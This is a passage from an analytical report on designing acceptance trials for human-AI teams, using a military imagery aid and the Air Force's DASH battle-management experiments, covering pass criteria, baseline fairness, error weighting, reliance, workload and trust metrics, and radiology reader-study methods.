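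The request for proposals makes it harder to keep the test secret, because it must outline how the test will work. Companies need to know the conditions and the scoring rule to design a good product, but not the actual footage, the order of events or the exact minute at which the video link will fail. Testers can check the company's records of its training data to make sure they include none of the trial footage, since the AI might otherwise do better in the trial than on new video.

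A company can also make its aid look more useful by making the unaided analysts perform worse. If they work on the company's own screen with the labels switched off, they may be slower and less accurate than on the equipment they know. The requirement for the imagery aid therefore specifies the unit's current equipment for the baseline. The trial should also vary whether analysts start with or without the aid, because otherwise practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

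Good development practice can cause a similar problem by accident. CNAS recommends placing operators with the developers early in a program, which should lead to a better screen. But after months on the project, those operators know the aid far better than a newcomer will, so they shouldn't take part in the acceptance trial.

The service has its own reasons to cheat. A program manager whose schedule depends on a pass can ask units for their best analysts, choose a quiet week or script the events so that little goes wrong. Random selection from named units and a stated workload make this harder, but only if someone outside the program office checks that the trial followed them. The test agency should publish the actual values of the nine fields from the trial next to the score, so that readers can see whether the 20 analysts had the specified 16 hours of training or were given 40.

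## Choosing the comparison and the pass mark

The requirement for the imagery aid combines fixed scores with a comparison against the same analysts working unaided. A program office could have chosen other pass criteria, and Team A would pass some and fail others with the same performance.

### Five possible criteria

Let *J* be the team's true accuracy, *H* the unaided operator's and *A* the AI's alone. "True" here means the score each would get over an unlimited number of vehicles, which a single trial can only estimate. Each pass criterion is a hypothesis about these numbers, and the trial has to produce enough evidence to support it:

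- **Fixed threshold:** *J* is at least a stated value, regardless of *H* and *A*.
- **Augmentation:** *J* is higher than *H*, sometimes by a stated minimum.
- **Synergy:** *J* is higher than both *H* and *A*.
- **Non-inferiority:** *J* is no more than a stated margin below the better of *H* and *A*.
- **No loss in any critical condition:** for each condition or kind of vehicle that the service names beforehand, the team does at least as well as the unaided operator.

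For the last criterion, suppose the service cares most about military vehicles and an unaided analyst finds 15 of the 20 in the set.

| Criterion | Team A (85.8%) | Team B (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% correct | Pass | Pass |
| At least 88% correct | Fail | Pass |
| Better than the unaided analyst (80%) | Pass | Pass |
| Better than both the analyst and the AI (90%) | Fail | Pass |
| No more than 5 points below the better of the two | Pass | Pass |
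| No more than 2 points below the better of the two | Fail | Pass |
| At least 15 of 20 military vehicles found | Depends on which labels she changes | Pass |

If Team A's analyst corrects three false alarms but relabels seven correctly identified military vehicles as civilian, as in the earlier example, her team finds only 7 of the 20. If she instead corrects three misses and relabels seven civilian vehicles as military, her team finds 17, though her overall accuracy is the same. Team B's analyst makes only four mistakes in total, so her team finds at least 16.

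Analysts using Team A's aid are almost six points more accurate than analysts working alone but less accurate than the AI alone, so a company selling the aid and a critic of it could each truthfully cite a different comparison.

Augmentation is the right minimum for most aids, because without the aid, analysts would work alone. Synergy can be too strict. Suppose an aid raises analysts' scores from 80 to 89 percent, and its AI alone scores 90. A service that required synergy would reject the aid, and if it couldn't use the AI alone for legal or practical reasons, its analysts would stay at 80. Synergy makes sense as a criterion if the service could use either the analysts or the AI alone. The MYSTIC DEPOT solicitation calls for evaluators to look for synergy.

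Team B achieves synergy overall, but it only ties with the AI by day and with the unaided analyst at night, so the whole gain comes from using each where it is stronger. A service could get the same 96 by ordering analysts to accept all the AI's labels by day and ignore them at night. Testers should therefore ask whether a simple rule like this would do as well as a complicated interface.

### Showing synergy takes two tests

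To show synergy, testers have to show that the team beats both the analyst alone and the AI alone. The aid passes only if both tests succeed.

Suppose each test has at most a one in ten chance of passing a team that isn't really better. With an aid that lacks synergy, the team is no better in at least one comparison, so its chance of passing both tests is also at most one in ten. Testers therefore don't need a stricter standard for each test because there are two. Statisticians call a procedure that requires passing every test an intersection-union test. If the company needed to win only one comparison, it would have two chances to pass by luck, and the risk of a false pass could approach one in five.

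Requiring a team to pass both tests makes good products fail more often. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real advantage and the results are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64 percent. In practice it is usually somewhat higher, because both tests use the same team score, but it can't exceed 80 percent. Team B leads the analyst by 16 points and the AI by only 6, so the comparison with the AI should determine the size of the trial.

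Comparing the team only with whichever component scored higher in the trial biases the result against the team. Suppose the analyst, the AI and the team are all truly 80 percent accurate, and testers score each on a separate set of 100 vehicles. Chance typically moves each score by about four points, and the higher of the two component scores averages about 82, so the team looks about two points worse than the "better" component. With only 20 night vehicles, the bias is about five points. It shrinks if everyone judges the same vehicles, and it nearly disappears if one component is clearly better. Testers can avoid it by specifying before the trial that they will compare the team with both the analyst and the AI. If they also want to report how large the synergy is, they can use data from developmental testing to decide which component is better, then measure the difference between that component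 and the team in the trial.

The AI's solo score should also come from the cut-off a service would choose if it used the AI alone, which is the higher one, where the AI scores 90. At the lower cut-off, an analyst with time to check every alert scores 93 with the AI, a gain of three points over the best single component. Comparing that 93 with the AI's solo score at the lower cut-off, 84, would overstate the gain as nine points.

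### How large a shortfall to accept

A trial gives only an estimate of how far a team falls short of the AI. Testers therefore calculate a range of plausible shortfalls, and the aid passes only if the worst of them is within the margin. Team A's estimated shortfall is 4.2 points. If that is give or take 3, the true figure could be as high as 7.2, and Team A fails with a five-point margin. A program office also can't claim that the team is as good as the AI just because a trial found no significant difference, since a small enough trial will rarely find one.

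The margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do in operations. The requirement for the imagery aid allows the share of military vehicles that analysts find to be up to two percentage points lower with the aid than without it. If 500 military vehicles appear in a unit's imagery each month, analysts could miss up to ten more of them. A commander might accept this for supply trucks if the aid greatly reduces the number of civilian vehicles reported as military, but probably not for missile launchers. Whoever is responsible for the mission should make that judgment before the trial and record the reasons.

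Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for a margin. The two versions of Team A are equally accurate, but they do different harm compared with the AI alone, which makes 6 misses and 4 false alarms:

| | Misses | False alarms | Less harmful than the AI alone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst corrects false alarms and spoils hits | 13 | 1 | A false alarm is more than 2⅓ times as bad as a miss |
| Analyst corrects misses and spoils civilian labels | 3 | 11 | A miss is more than 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm |

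The first version adds seven misses and removes three false alarms. The second does the reverse. Setting separate margins for misses and false alarms is better.

A margin measured against the AI must also be smaller than the AI's lead over the unaided analyst. That lead is ten points, so a team could pass with a ten-point margin while doing no better than the analyst alone. Small trials can only support wide margins, so a program office may be tempted to choose whatever margin its planned trial can demonstrate. If that margin is wider than the commander can tolerate, the office needs a larger trial.

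A requirement of "no loss" in a critical condition also needs a margin, because testers can only show that any loss is smaller than a stated amount. Team B's analyst does equally well at night with and without the aid, and no trial, however large, can reliably show an improvement when the two are truly tied.

### A fair baseline

The requirement for the imagery aid already sets today's crew with its current equipment as the baseline. The two sides of the comparison also need equal preparation. If analysts get 16 hours of training on the aid and no extra practice without it, some of the gain may come from spending 16 hours on imagery. The fairest solution is to give them the same number of hours with their current equipment. The service should find out whether practice alone would produce the same gain before it buys software, though a program manager might reasonably object that units would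 never provide those hours.

Analysts should have the same time limit with and without the aid. They also can't judge the same footage twice, because they may remember it, so testers need two sets of comparable difficulty, here called X and Y. With 20 analysts, five can follow each of these orders:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X without the aid | Y with the aid |
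| 2 | Y without the aid | X with the aid |
| 3 | X with the aid | Y without the aid |
| 4 | Y with the aid | X without the aid |

Suppose the aid adds two points and analysts improve by four points in their second session just from practice. If everyone uses the aid second, it appears to add six points and clears the required minimum of five. In the balanced design, practice raises the aided and unaided averages by two points each, so the measured gain is the true two points. If footage X is easier than Y, the difference cancels out in the same way.

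This design can still mislead if using the aid changes how analysts work afterwards. Some may learn from its labels where to look and later do better without it, which would make the aid seem less useful. Others may come to rely on it and do worse without it. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, though that leaves them with half the data.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

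The Air Force's battle management experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), show how easily a comparison can shift from assessing the human-machine team to assessing the software. In a typical round, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for part of the battle management work while military operators try them out. The experiments are meant to guide development, so it would be unfair to judge them as acceptance trials, but an official could easily cite their results as a reason to buy.

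In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the tools recommended which weapon to use against a target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, on speed, quantity and quality. That is the right comparison for augmentation. But the published figures mainly describe the software, which made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and was about as accurate as people.

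Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid options. The tools ranked their options, so an officer wouldn't have to read them all. But a commander needs to know how often the option she chooses is valid, and the official account doesn't include that figure.

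Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The tools could still have been as accurate as people, as claimed, since people also make bad plans. But the errors make the time saving less certain, because an officer who needs one minute to check each plan would spend ten minutes checking all ten.

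The order of events also affects the comparison. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an airman said the task took about ten minutes in the baseline run and much less with the tools. Meanwhile, developers had sat beside the operators and used their feedback to improve the software. That is a good way to build a tool, but by the end the operators had practiced the task and the tools suited them in particular.

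DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, or sequences of steps for problems such as attacking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

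Colonel Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training, which combined air, sea, space and other forces, and allowed them an hour. Most participants had experience only in air operations. One enlisted airman with two years' training had never worked with electronic warfare. The organizers also put people under stress, which had no effect on the software, and used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data that operators know.

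People and AI received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company with the 97 percent tool first reformatted the data and translated the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is just one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

So the 48 percent is a baseline for unfamiliar problems under pressure. The Air Force has good reason to measure that, because operators could face such problems in a war, but the figure doesn't show how well they plan the missions they train for.

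The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the top score after the event overstates that tool's reliability. If seven tools each produced 30 plans and every tool were truly 80 percent reliable, the best score would still average about 89 percent by luck. The human figure seems to describe typical performance, so the comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a service that wanted to buy the winning tool should test it again on new problems before expecting 97 percent.

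The Air Force published figures for people and for the best AI, but neither account of DASH 3 gives a joint result, such as how often operators using a tool ended up with a viable plan. A decision to field a tool depends on that joint result. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests operators expected to edit the plans. Editing could improve or damage them. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable, operators have to fix bad plans at about 32 times the rate at which they spoil good ones to match the tool working alone.

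The Air Force ran more rounds in 2026. One in May, called MASH, linked three AI functions, from identifying options for a target to generating full courses of action. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This makes it easier to compare companies, because differences in screen design don't affect the results. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could do five or six in the same time. Since the unaided work came first, some of this gain could come from practice, though practice alone probably wouldn't make a team five times faster. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

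Another DASH round followed in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured both the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools. Both measurements are needed to judge augmentation, but Henley gives no performance figures. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published a clear joint accuracy score from any round. The nearest may be its claim that AI made planning seven times faster in DASH 1 with no more mistakes than people made, but it is unclear whether that describes the software or crews using it.

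### If the AI alone does better than the team

If the AI alone outperforms the team in a trial, as it does with Team A, a service can remove the analyst, change how she works with the AI, or accept the team's lower performance because it wants a person to decide.

Removing her would prevent about four errors in every hundred vehicles. The officers who run DASH don't argue for removing the person entirely. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". Ohlund comes closer to supporting removal, at least from the earlier steps. He described the computer making and ranking all the recommendations, while the person makes only some final decisions.

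The service should probably remove the analyst from some imagery work. If a headquarters only wants to estimate how much traffic uses a road, nobody will attack a vehicle because of one label, so the more accurate count is better. But the AI should first have to outperform the team in each critical condition, and Team B's AI would fail to do that at night.

The case for accepting the loss is strongest when a label could lead to an attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgment essential for complying with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. General Claude also wants a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future", but partly to check that the AI's plans will work. That reason could weaken as the tools improve, but the legal argument would still apply to a highly accurate AI.

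American policy calls for human judgment but doesn't specify how much. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this rule covers autonomous weapons, it can't mean that a person has to approve every shot. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover an imagery aid that only labels vehicles. A service could therefore be required to keep a person in a strike decision and still be free to automate the labeling that comes before it.

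That distinction weakens the argument for removing people from decisions about force. A four-point loss in labeling is poor evidence that a machine should decide whether to attack, because a military target alone does not make an attack lawful. Someone also has to consider the civilians nearby and the expected military gain, and a trial that scores vehicle labels does not measure either of these.

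But keeping a person for moral reasons makes sense only if she exercises judgment, because an analyst who approves every label protects nobody from the AI's mistakes. A service that keeps her as a safeguard should set a minimum for how many dangerous errors she catches, such as civilian vehicles labeled military. If the law rules out using the AI alone, the service should compare the team with other lawful arrangements and drop synergy as a pass criterion. It should still publish the AI's own score, so that whoever accepts the loss in performance knows how large it is.

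Before accepting it, the service should try to change how the analyst and the AI work together. The DASH organizers do this by seating developers beside operators, and Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback suggest better training as another option. The service can use the logs to decide where to start. Suppose they show that Team A's analyst makes her three corrections among the AI's four false alarms but changes correct labels to wrong ones throughout the set. The service could restrict her to checking the 18 vehicles that the AI labels military. She would still reject three false alarms, and at her usual rate she would wrongly reject only about one of the 14 real military vehicles. The team would get 92 right, two more than the AI alone, and a person would still check every label that might lead to an attack. But the team would find 13 military vehicles, one fewer than the AI alone,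 so a commander looking for missile launchers might still prefer the AI's unchecked labels.

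## What to measure besides correct answers

The pass criteria so far mostly count correct labels. A commander who acts on the analyst's reports also cares which errors she makes, how quickly she reports, how many vehicles she labels and how well she performs if the aid stops working. These outcome measures describe results that matter to the mission, however the analyst produces them. Process measures describe how she works: how often she follows the AI, how demanding she finds the task, how well she understands the scene, how she communicates and how much she trusts the aid.

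A service can base acceptance on outcome measures, but should normally use process measures only to explain a result. If analysts find more military vehicles with the aid and make no more mistakes about civilian ones, a low trust rating is a poor reason to reject the aid. If they find fewer, the rating may help explain why. A process measure should have its own pass mark only when it can indicate harm that the trial is too short to reveal. For example, analysts might stay accurate for one four-hour shift by working harder than anyone could sustain for a month.

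### Errors weighted by their consequences

Suppose two teams, C and D, each classify 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military. Each makes 142 errors, so both are 85.8 percent accurate, the same as Team A. Team C misses 120 military vehicles and makes 22 false identifications, in which the analyst's final report calls a civilian vehicle military. Team D misses 40 military vehicles and makes 102 false identifications.

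To weight the errors, testers multiply each count by how harmful that kind of error is and add the results. If a false identification is ten times as harmful as a miss, Team C's loss is 120 + 10 × 22, or 340, and Team D's is 40 + 10 × 102, or 1,060. The table also includes the unaided analyst from the running example, who makes 5 misses and 15 false identifications per hundred vehicles.

| | Misses | False identifications | Loss if a false identification costs 10 times a miss | Loss if a miss costs 10 times a false identification |
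|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analyst | 50 | 150 | 1,550 | 650 |
| Team C | 120 | 22 | 340 | 1,222 |
| Team D | 40 | 102 | 1,060 | 502 |

Team D makes fewer errors of both kinds than the unaided analyst, so it does better however the errors are weighted. Team C does better than the unaided analyst only if a miss is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a false identification. A service looking for missile launchers could therefore be worse off with Team C's aid, even though accuracy would rise by almost six points.

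The loss also depends on the mix of vehicles. Over a town where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the same error rates would give Team C about 6 misses and 27 false identifications per thousand vehicles, and Team D about 2 misses and 126 false identifications. Team C would have the lower loss even if a miss counted ten times as much as a false identification (87 against 146). Testers have to weight the trial results to match the mix of vehicles expected on the mission before they calculate the loss.

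Whoever is responsible for the mission has to choose the cost ratio before the trial, as with a margin, because no experiment can supply it. If people disagree, testers can report the ratio at which the decision changes. It is often easier to agree on whether the true ratio is above or below that point than on an exact figure. Officers who can't agree whether a miss is five or ten times as bad as a false alarm may all agree that it is more than twice as bad.

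Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) describe a similar calculation, called "optimality", in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*. It combines the value of each possible outcome with its probability, but they warn that it usually requires more information than people have when they make real decisions. Even a single weight for all misses is a simplification, because missing a fuel truck is less serious than missing a launcher. A low total can also hide an unacceptable result. Team C has the lowest loss in its column, 340, but found only 80 of the 200 military vehicles. The service therefore still needs a minimum standard for each kind of error alongside the weighted loss.

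### Speed, volume and mission results

Time to a sound decision runs from when a vehicle enters the frame to when the analyst reports it correctly. An average of these times can mislead because it leaves out vehicles that she never reports correctly. If an aid causes her to misreport the hardest ones, she appears faster. Testers should instead report the share of all vehicles that she classifies correctly within 10 seconds, within 20 seconds and so on.

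People can usually work faster if they accept more mistakes, so testers need to consider speed and accuracy together. Suppose analysts take 12 seconds per vehicle with the aid and score 82 percent, while without it they take 20 seconds and score 84. The aid may have made them better at the task, or its labels may have led them to hurry. To find out, testers can have the same analysts work unaided with a 12-second limit. If they score 75, the aid adds seven points at that pace. If they score 82, the time limit alone produces the same speed and accuracy as the aid.

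The DASH experiments aimed to make decisions both faster and better, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. A tool can easily do one without the other, so the Air Force should publish figures for both speed and quality from the same operators on the same problems.

Volume is the number of vehicles the analyst handles in an hour. If she goes from 30 an hour to 50 and stays 80 percent accurate, her correct reports rise from 24 to 40, but her wrong ones rise from 6 to 10. This is a clear gain if nobody would otherwise have looked at the extra vehicles, and less clear if someone else has to investigate every report. Simple footage can easily inflate volume, so the comparison needs the same mix of vehicles.

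The mission result, such as whether a commander found a convoy in time, comes closest to what the service wants. But a trial may include only a dozen missions, and weather, luck and other units affect each one. Wojton and colleagues add that a team can complete its mission even though the person or the machine performed poorly, so success doesn't show that the team has no weaknesses. For most aids, the analyst's report is a better basis for acceptance.

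Testers should still watch at least some complete missions, because an accurate system can fail in use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes. It was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests, but was unusable in clinics in Thailand because of working conditions that its developers discovered only in the field.

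### Recovery after the AI fails

An analyst who has relied on an aid's labels for hours may need time to take over when the labels stop or become wrong. Researchers call this delay out-of-the-loop recovery time. To measure it, testers make the aid fail when the analyst doesn't expect it, then record how long she takes to notice and how long to return to her normal unaided performance. The number of military vehicles she misses in the meantime is more useful to a commander than the time alone.

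Recovery depends heavily on the kind of failure. Analysts notice a blank screen at once, but they may take an hour to notice that an aid has started labeling every truck as civilian. A trial that stages only blank screens will therefore make recovery look easy. It is also hard to surprise the same analyst twice, because an analyst who has just seen one staged failure will watch for the next. A trial with 20 analysts yields only 20 first reactions, and even those may be better than they would be in real use if the analysts expect staged failures.

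The National Academies found that methods for measuring a team's resilience, or how well it adapts to unexpected conditions, were still at an early stage and needed more research. A service can accept an imagery aid without a general measure of resilience by naming two or three failures it considers likely and setting a maximum number of missed vehicles for each.

### Reliance in the logs

The simplest reliance rate is the share of cases in which the analyst's final answer matches the AI's label. It is a poor measure of whether she relied on the AI appropriately. In every hundred cases, Team A's analyst keeps about 83 correct labels and 7 wrong ones, so she agrees with the AI 90 percent of the time. A perfect analyst would keep all 90 correct labels and reject all 10 wrong ones, which is also 90 percent agreement. But Team A gets about 86 cases right, while the perfect analyst would get all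 100 right.

Testers therefore need two rates, the share of correct labels that the analyst keeps and the share of wrong labels that she corrects (*k* and *c* in the earlier formula). Testers must know the correct label for every vehicle to calculate either rate. Their estimate of the correction rate will be much less certain if the AI is accurate, because the analyst will see few wrong labels.

These rates don't show that the label influenced the analyst, since she may have reached the same answer alone. The West Point experiment addressed this by having cadets answer before and after they saw the advice. But answering first makes people form their own opinion, which an analyst who sees the label immediately may never do. A trial should use the procedure that units will follow. If testers want to know how the label changes her judgment, they can run the two-answer version separately.

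An analyst's click doesn't show whether she looked at the picture. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists eye tracking and how long someone looks at a part of the screen among the ways to measure attention. If the analyst accepts a label without looking at the vehicle, her correct answer counts in full toward her score but is worth little as a safeguard.

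*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) lists appropriate reliance among "human-centric outcomes". Treating it as an outcome makes sense if a military service keeps a person to guard against dangerous errors. Otherwise, appropriate reliance is useful only because it leads to better reports.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of an operator's physical or mental resources that a task demands. The best-known questionnaire for measuring it is NASA-TLX, in which the operator rates six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well she thinks she performed. Testers average the six ratings, or weight them by how much each mattered to her, to get a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean more workload.

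The scale has no natural pass mark. A score of 60 doesn't mean someone is using 60 percent of her capacity, and two people who find the same work equally easy can give different ratings. The score is most useful for comparing the same analyst with and without the aid. Even then, the total can hide a change. If the aid lowers mental demand from 70 to 40 but raises frustration from 20 to 50, the simple average stays the same. The company would see the rise in frustration in the six separate ratings and know to look for something annoying in the screen design.

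Because the analyst fills in NASA-TLX afterwards, she may also forget a few overwhelming minutes in a quiet shift. Wojton and colleagues mention single-question scales, which are quicker and so easier to use during the work. Lower workload isn't always good, because an analyst with very little to do may stop paying attention, and her low workload ratings will make the aid look like a success.

Researchers usually divide situation awareness into three levels: noticing what is in the scene, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In a freeze-probe test, the tester stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions at each level. For the imagery aid, the tester might ask how many vehicles were in view, which were traveling together and which road they would reach first. The score is the percentage of answers that match the simulation's records.

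Freezing the exercise to question the analyst about the scene is more objective than asking how aware she felt, since she can't report what she failed to notice. But the score depends on the questions. If the aid reliably tracks how many vehicles are in view, she has no reason to memorize the number, and her score may fall although nothing has gone wrong. Guessing also inflates the score, because someone who knows nothing will on average get half of the two-choice questions right. And testers can't freeze a real drone or a live exercise, so they must use a simulator or recorded footage. They should choose questions whose answers the analyst needs for her next decision, and leave some sessions uninterrupted to check whether the freezes change how she works.

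### Communication

Communication matters more in battle management, where a crew works together, than for a lone analyst with an imagery aid. Testers can record who contacts whom, when and how often without interrupting anyone. The National Academies note that researchers use these patterns more than the content of the messages. One study they cite found that an AI teammate volunteered information less than human teammates did. Over time the people on its team also volunteered less, and coordination suffered.

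Message counts can mislead. A busy channel may mean that a crew is cooperating well or that it is trying to sort out a misunderstanding. A chart of message flow before Patriot's second shootdown in 2003 would have shown that the batteries obeyed an order, but not that automatic mode had turned it into an order to fire. Someone has to read or listen to at least the messages around each serious error.

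### Why trust is no substitute for appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude. Wojton and colleagues use a standard definition, the belief that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. On a typical questionnaire, operators rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "the system is dependable", often from 1 to 7, and their answers are averaged. The average measures how favorably operators regard the system, but not whether their opinion is justified.

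Team B's analyst trusts the AI's labels completely by day and doubts them at night, when half are wrong. If asked to rate the aid's dependability, she might reasonably answer 5, while an analyst who accepts every label might answer 7. The second analyst's team scores 90, six points less than Team B, so a program office that treated high trust as a success would prefer the worse team. Low trust wouldn't be a better goal, because an analyst who distrusts the aid may overrule correct labels.

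People also don't always act on their attitudes. An analyst watching four feeds may doubt the labels and pass them on anyway because she has no time to check, and another may follow them because her commander told her to. A company could probably raise trust ratings with a more polished screen without changing the error rate.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure trust. The National Academies found a growing number of competing methods that had yet to be shown to give consistent results (reliability) and to measure trust rather than something else, such as whether people like the product (validity). The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also warns that evaluating a team takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions.

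A prediction task is often more informative. The tester shows the analyst a set of new images and asks whether the aid will label each vehicle correctly. If she expects errors in the night images and the aid makes them, she understands its weaknesses. She may still fail to use that knowledge under time pressure, so testers also need the reliance logs. A trust questionnaire, read alongside the logs, can help explain a poor result. If an analyst overrules correct labels and reports low trust, she may have seen too many false alarms. If she reports high trust, she may have misread the screen.

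### The search for a standard set

Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared their framework for the Pentagon's operational test office. It sorts measures into three groups. Capabilities are what the team can do before the task begins, interactions are how its members work together during the task, and performance outcomes are the results.

| Group | Examples from the framework | What testers might check for the imagery aid |
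|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Knowledge of the mission and of the teammate, clear roles | Has the analyst learned that the AI is weak at night? |
| Interactions | Situation awareness, trust, intervening in a teammate's actions | Does she examine the night vehicles herself? |
| Performance outcomes | Task success, timeliness, optimality | How many vehicles does she report correctly within 20 seconds? |

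This arrangement helps identify the cause of a failure. If Team A's analyst doesn't know where the AI goes wrong, she needs better training. If she knows but doesn't check the labels, the screen or her workload is a more likely cause.

Wojton and colleagues say that the framework can show whether a team is effective in general, not just on the task testers observed. This is plausible, but good teamwork on one task is evidence about another only if someone has shown that the chosen measures predict performance on both.

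The framework has about 25 measures for the team alone, plus more for the person and the machine, and an imagery program doesn't need most of them. Wojton and colleagues define a tool as something that handles inputs and performs assigned functions, and a teammate as something that pursues the same goal as the person and coordinates its actions with hers. An aid that only labels vehicles is a tool by this definition, and they think existing methods measure people who use tools well. Evaluating a drone that decides where to search for survivors, then directs a ground robot to rescue them, requires much more of the framework.

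Damacharla and colleagues looked for measures that all human-machine teams could share but found "no agreed-upon set of benchmark metrics", which they blamed on the wide range of applications. Even a single term could have several meanings. For example, researchers had used "neglect tolerance" both for how long a machine could operate without attention and for the time it spent idle.

This still seems to be true in 2026. Chen, Yoon and colleagues again called for standardized benchmarks in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey with two co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory. They compared twelve earlier reviews and judged that only two had covered metrics fully, while five had not covered them at all. In August 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* was still proposing its own set of metrics, with separate groups for the team's task performance and for effects on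 people.

The lack of a standard is mainly a problem for people who want to compare results across programs, as the planners of MYSTIC DEPOT do. A single program can define its own measures before the trial, and it shouldn't put off counting missed vehicles until researchers agree about trust.

### The danger of a single score

Officials who receive a dozen measures will want to combine them into one number. Suppose a program office gives accuracy half the weight and splits the rest equally between speed and usability, each scored out of 100. One aid gets 80 for accuracy and 90 for each of the other two, totaling 85. A second gets 90 for accuracy and 75 for each of the other two, totaling 82.5. The first scores higher overall, although analysts using it make twice as many errors.

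Usability and accuracy shouldn't be merged into one score, because nobody can sensibly say how many points of usability make up for a wrongly identified bus. Misses and false identifications can be weighted against each other, since both harm the mission and a commander can explain why one is worse. A merged score also encourages a company to improve whatever is cheapest, which is more likely to be the screen's appearance than the system's errors at night.

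A program office has to make trade-offs, and refusing to combine measures could leave the decision to whoever argues most persuasively after the trial. The office can set minimums for a few outcomes, reject any aid that misses one, and compare the remaining aids by weighted loss. It should keep the list of minimums short. An aid with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of six tests will pass all six only about 53 percent of the time. Adding pass marks for trust, workload and situation awareness would lower that chance further and could lead the service to reject an aid that helps its analysts find the right vehicles.

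## What radiology's reader studies offer military testers

Radiologists who search X-rays with the help of software do much the same job as imagery analysts, and researchers have spent decades working out how to test whether the software helps. They usually run a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers judge the same cases with and without the aid. Military testers can borrow most of the design and nearly all of the statistical methods.

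### How a reader study works

Researchers first collect cases for which they know the right answer. In breast screening, a case is one woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's advice to companies that make reading aids, says that clinicians who help determine the right answers should not also be readers in the study.

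Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers usually add cancer cases to the test set. The FDA accepts this, and it also accepts adding difficult cases if the aid's intended users would encounter them. But it advises against choosing cases by how the aid performed on them. For the imagery aid, testers could add footage of trucks in snow because the AI is weak there, but they shouldn't hand-pick individual trucks it mislabeled.

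The researchers then recruit readers who resemble the aid's future users. In a "fully crossed" study, every reader judges every case both with and without the aid, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

The order of the readings depends on how people will use the aid. If the software offers a second look, each reader records an answer, sees the software's marks and may then revise it. This is quick, but she also gets extra time on each case, and she may be careless at first because she knows help is coming. If the marks are on the screen from the start, as with the imagery aid, researchers use a cross-over design. Readers judge half the cases with the aid and half without it, then return at least four weeks later and swap. The gap gives them time to forget the cases, and the swap cancels any general difference between the two sessions.

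The four-group design described earlier avoids the memory problem by using two sets of footage. The cross-over design compares each analyst's results on the same vehicles, so testers don't need two equally difficult sets. But the analysts have to come back a month later, and they may remember striking footage longer than radiologists remember a mammogram.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

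Sensitivity and specificity are two of the usual scores in reader studies. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of military vehicles that the analyst finds. Specificity is the share of civilian vehicles that she correctly calls civilian. The unaided analyst in the running example has a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of about 81 percent.

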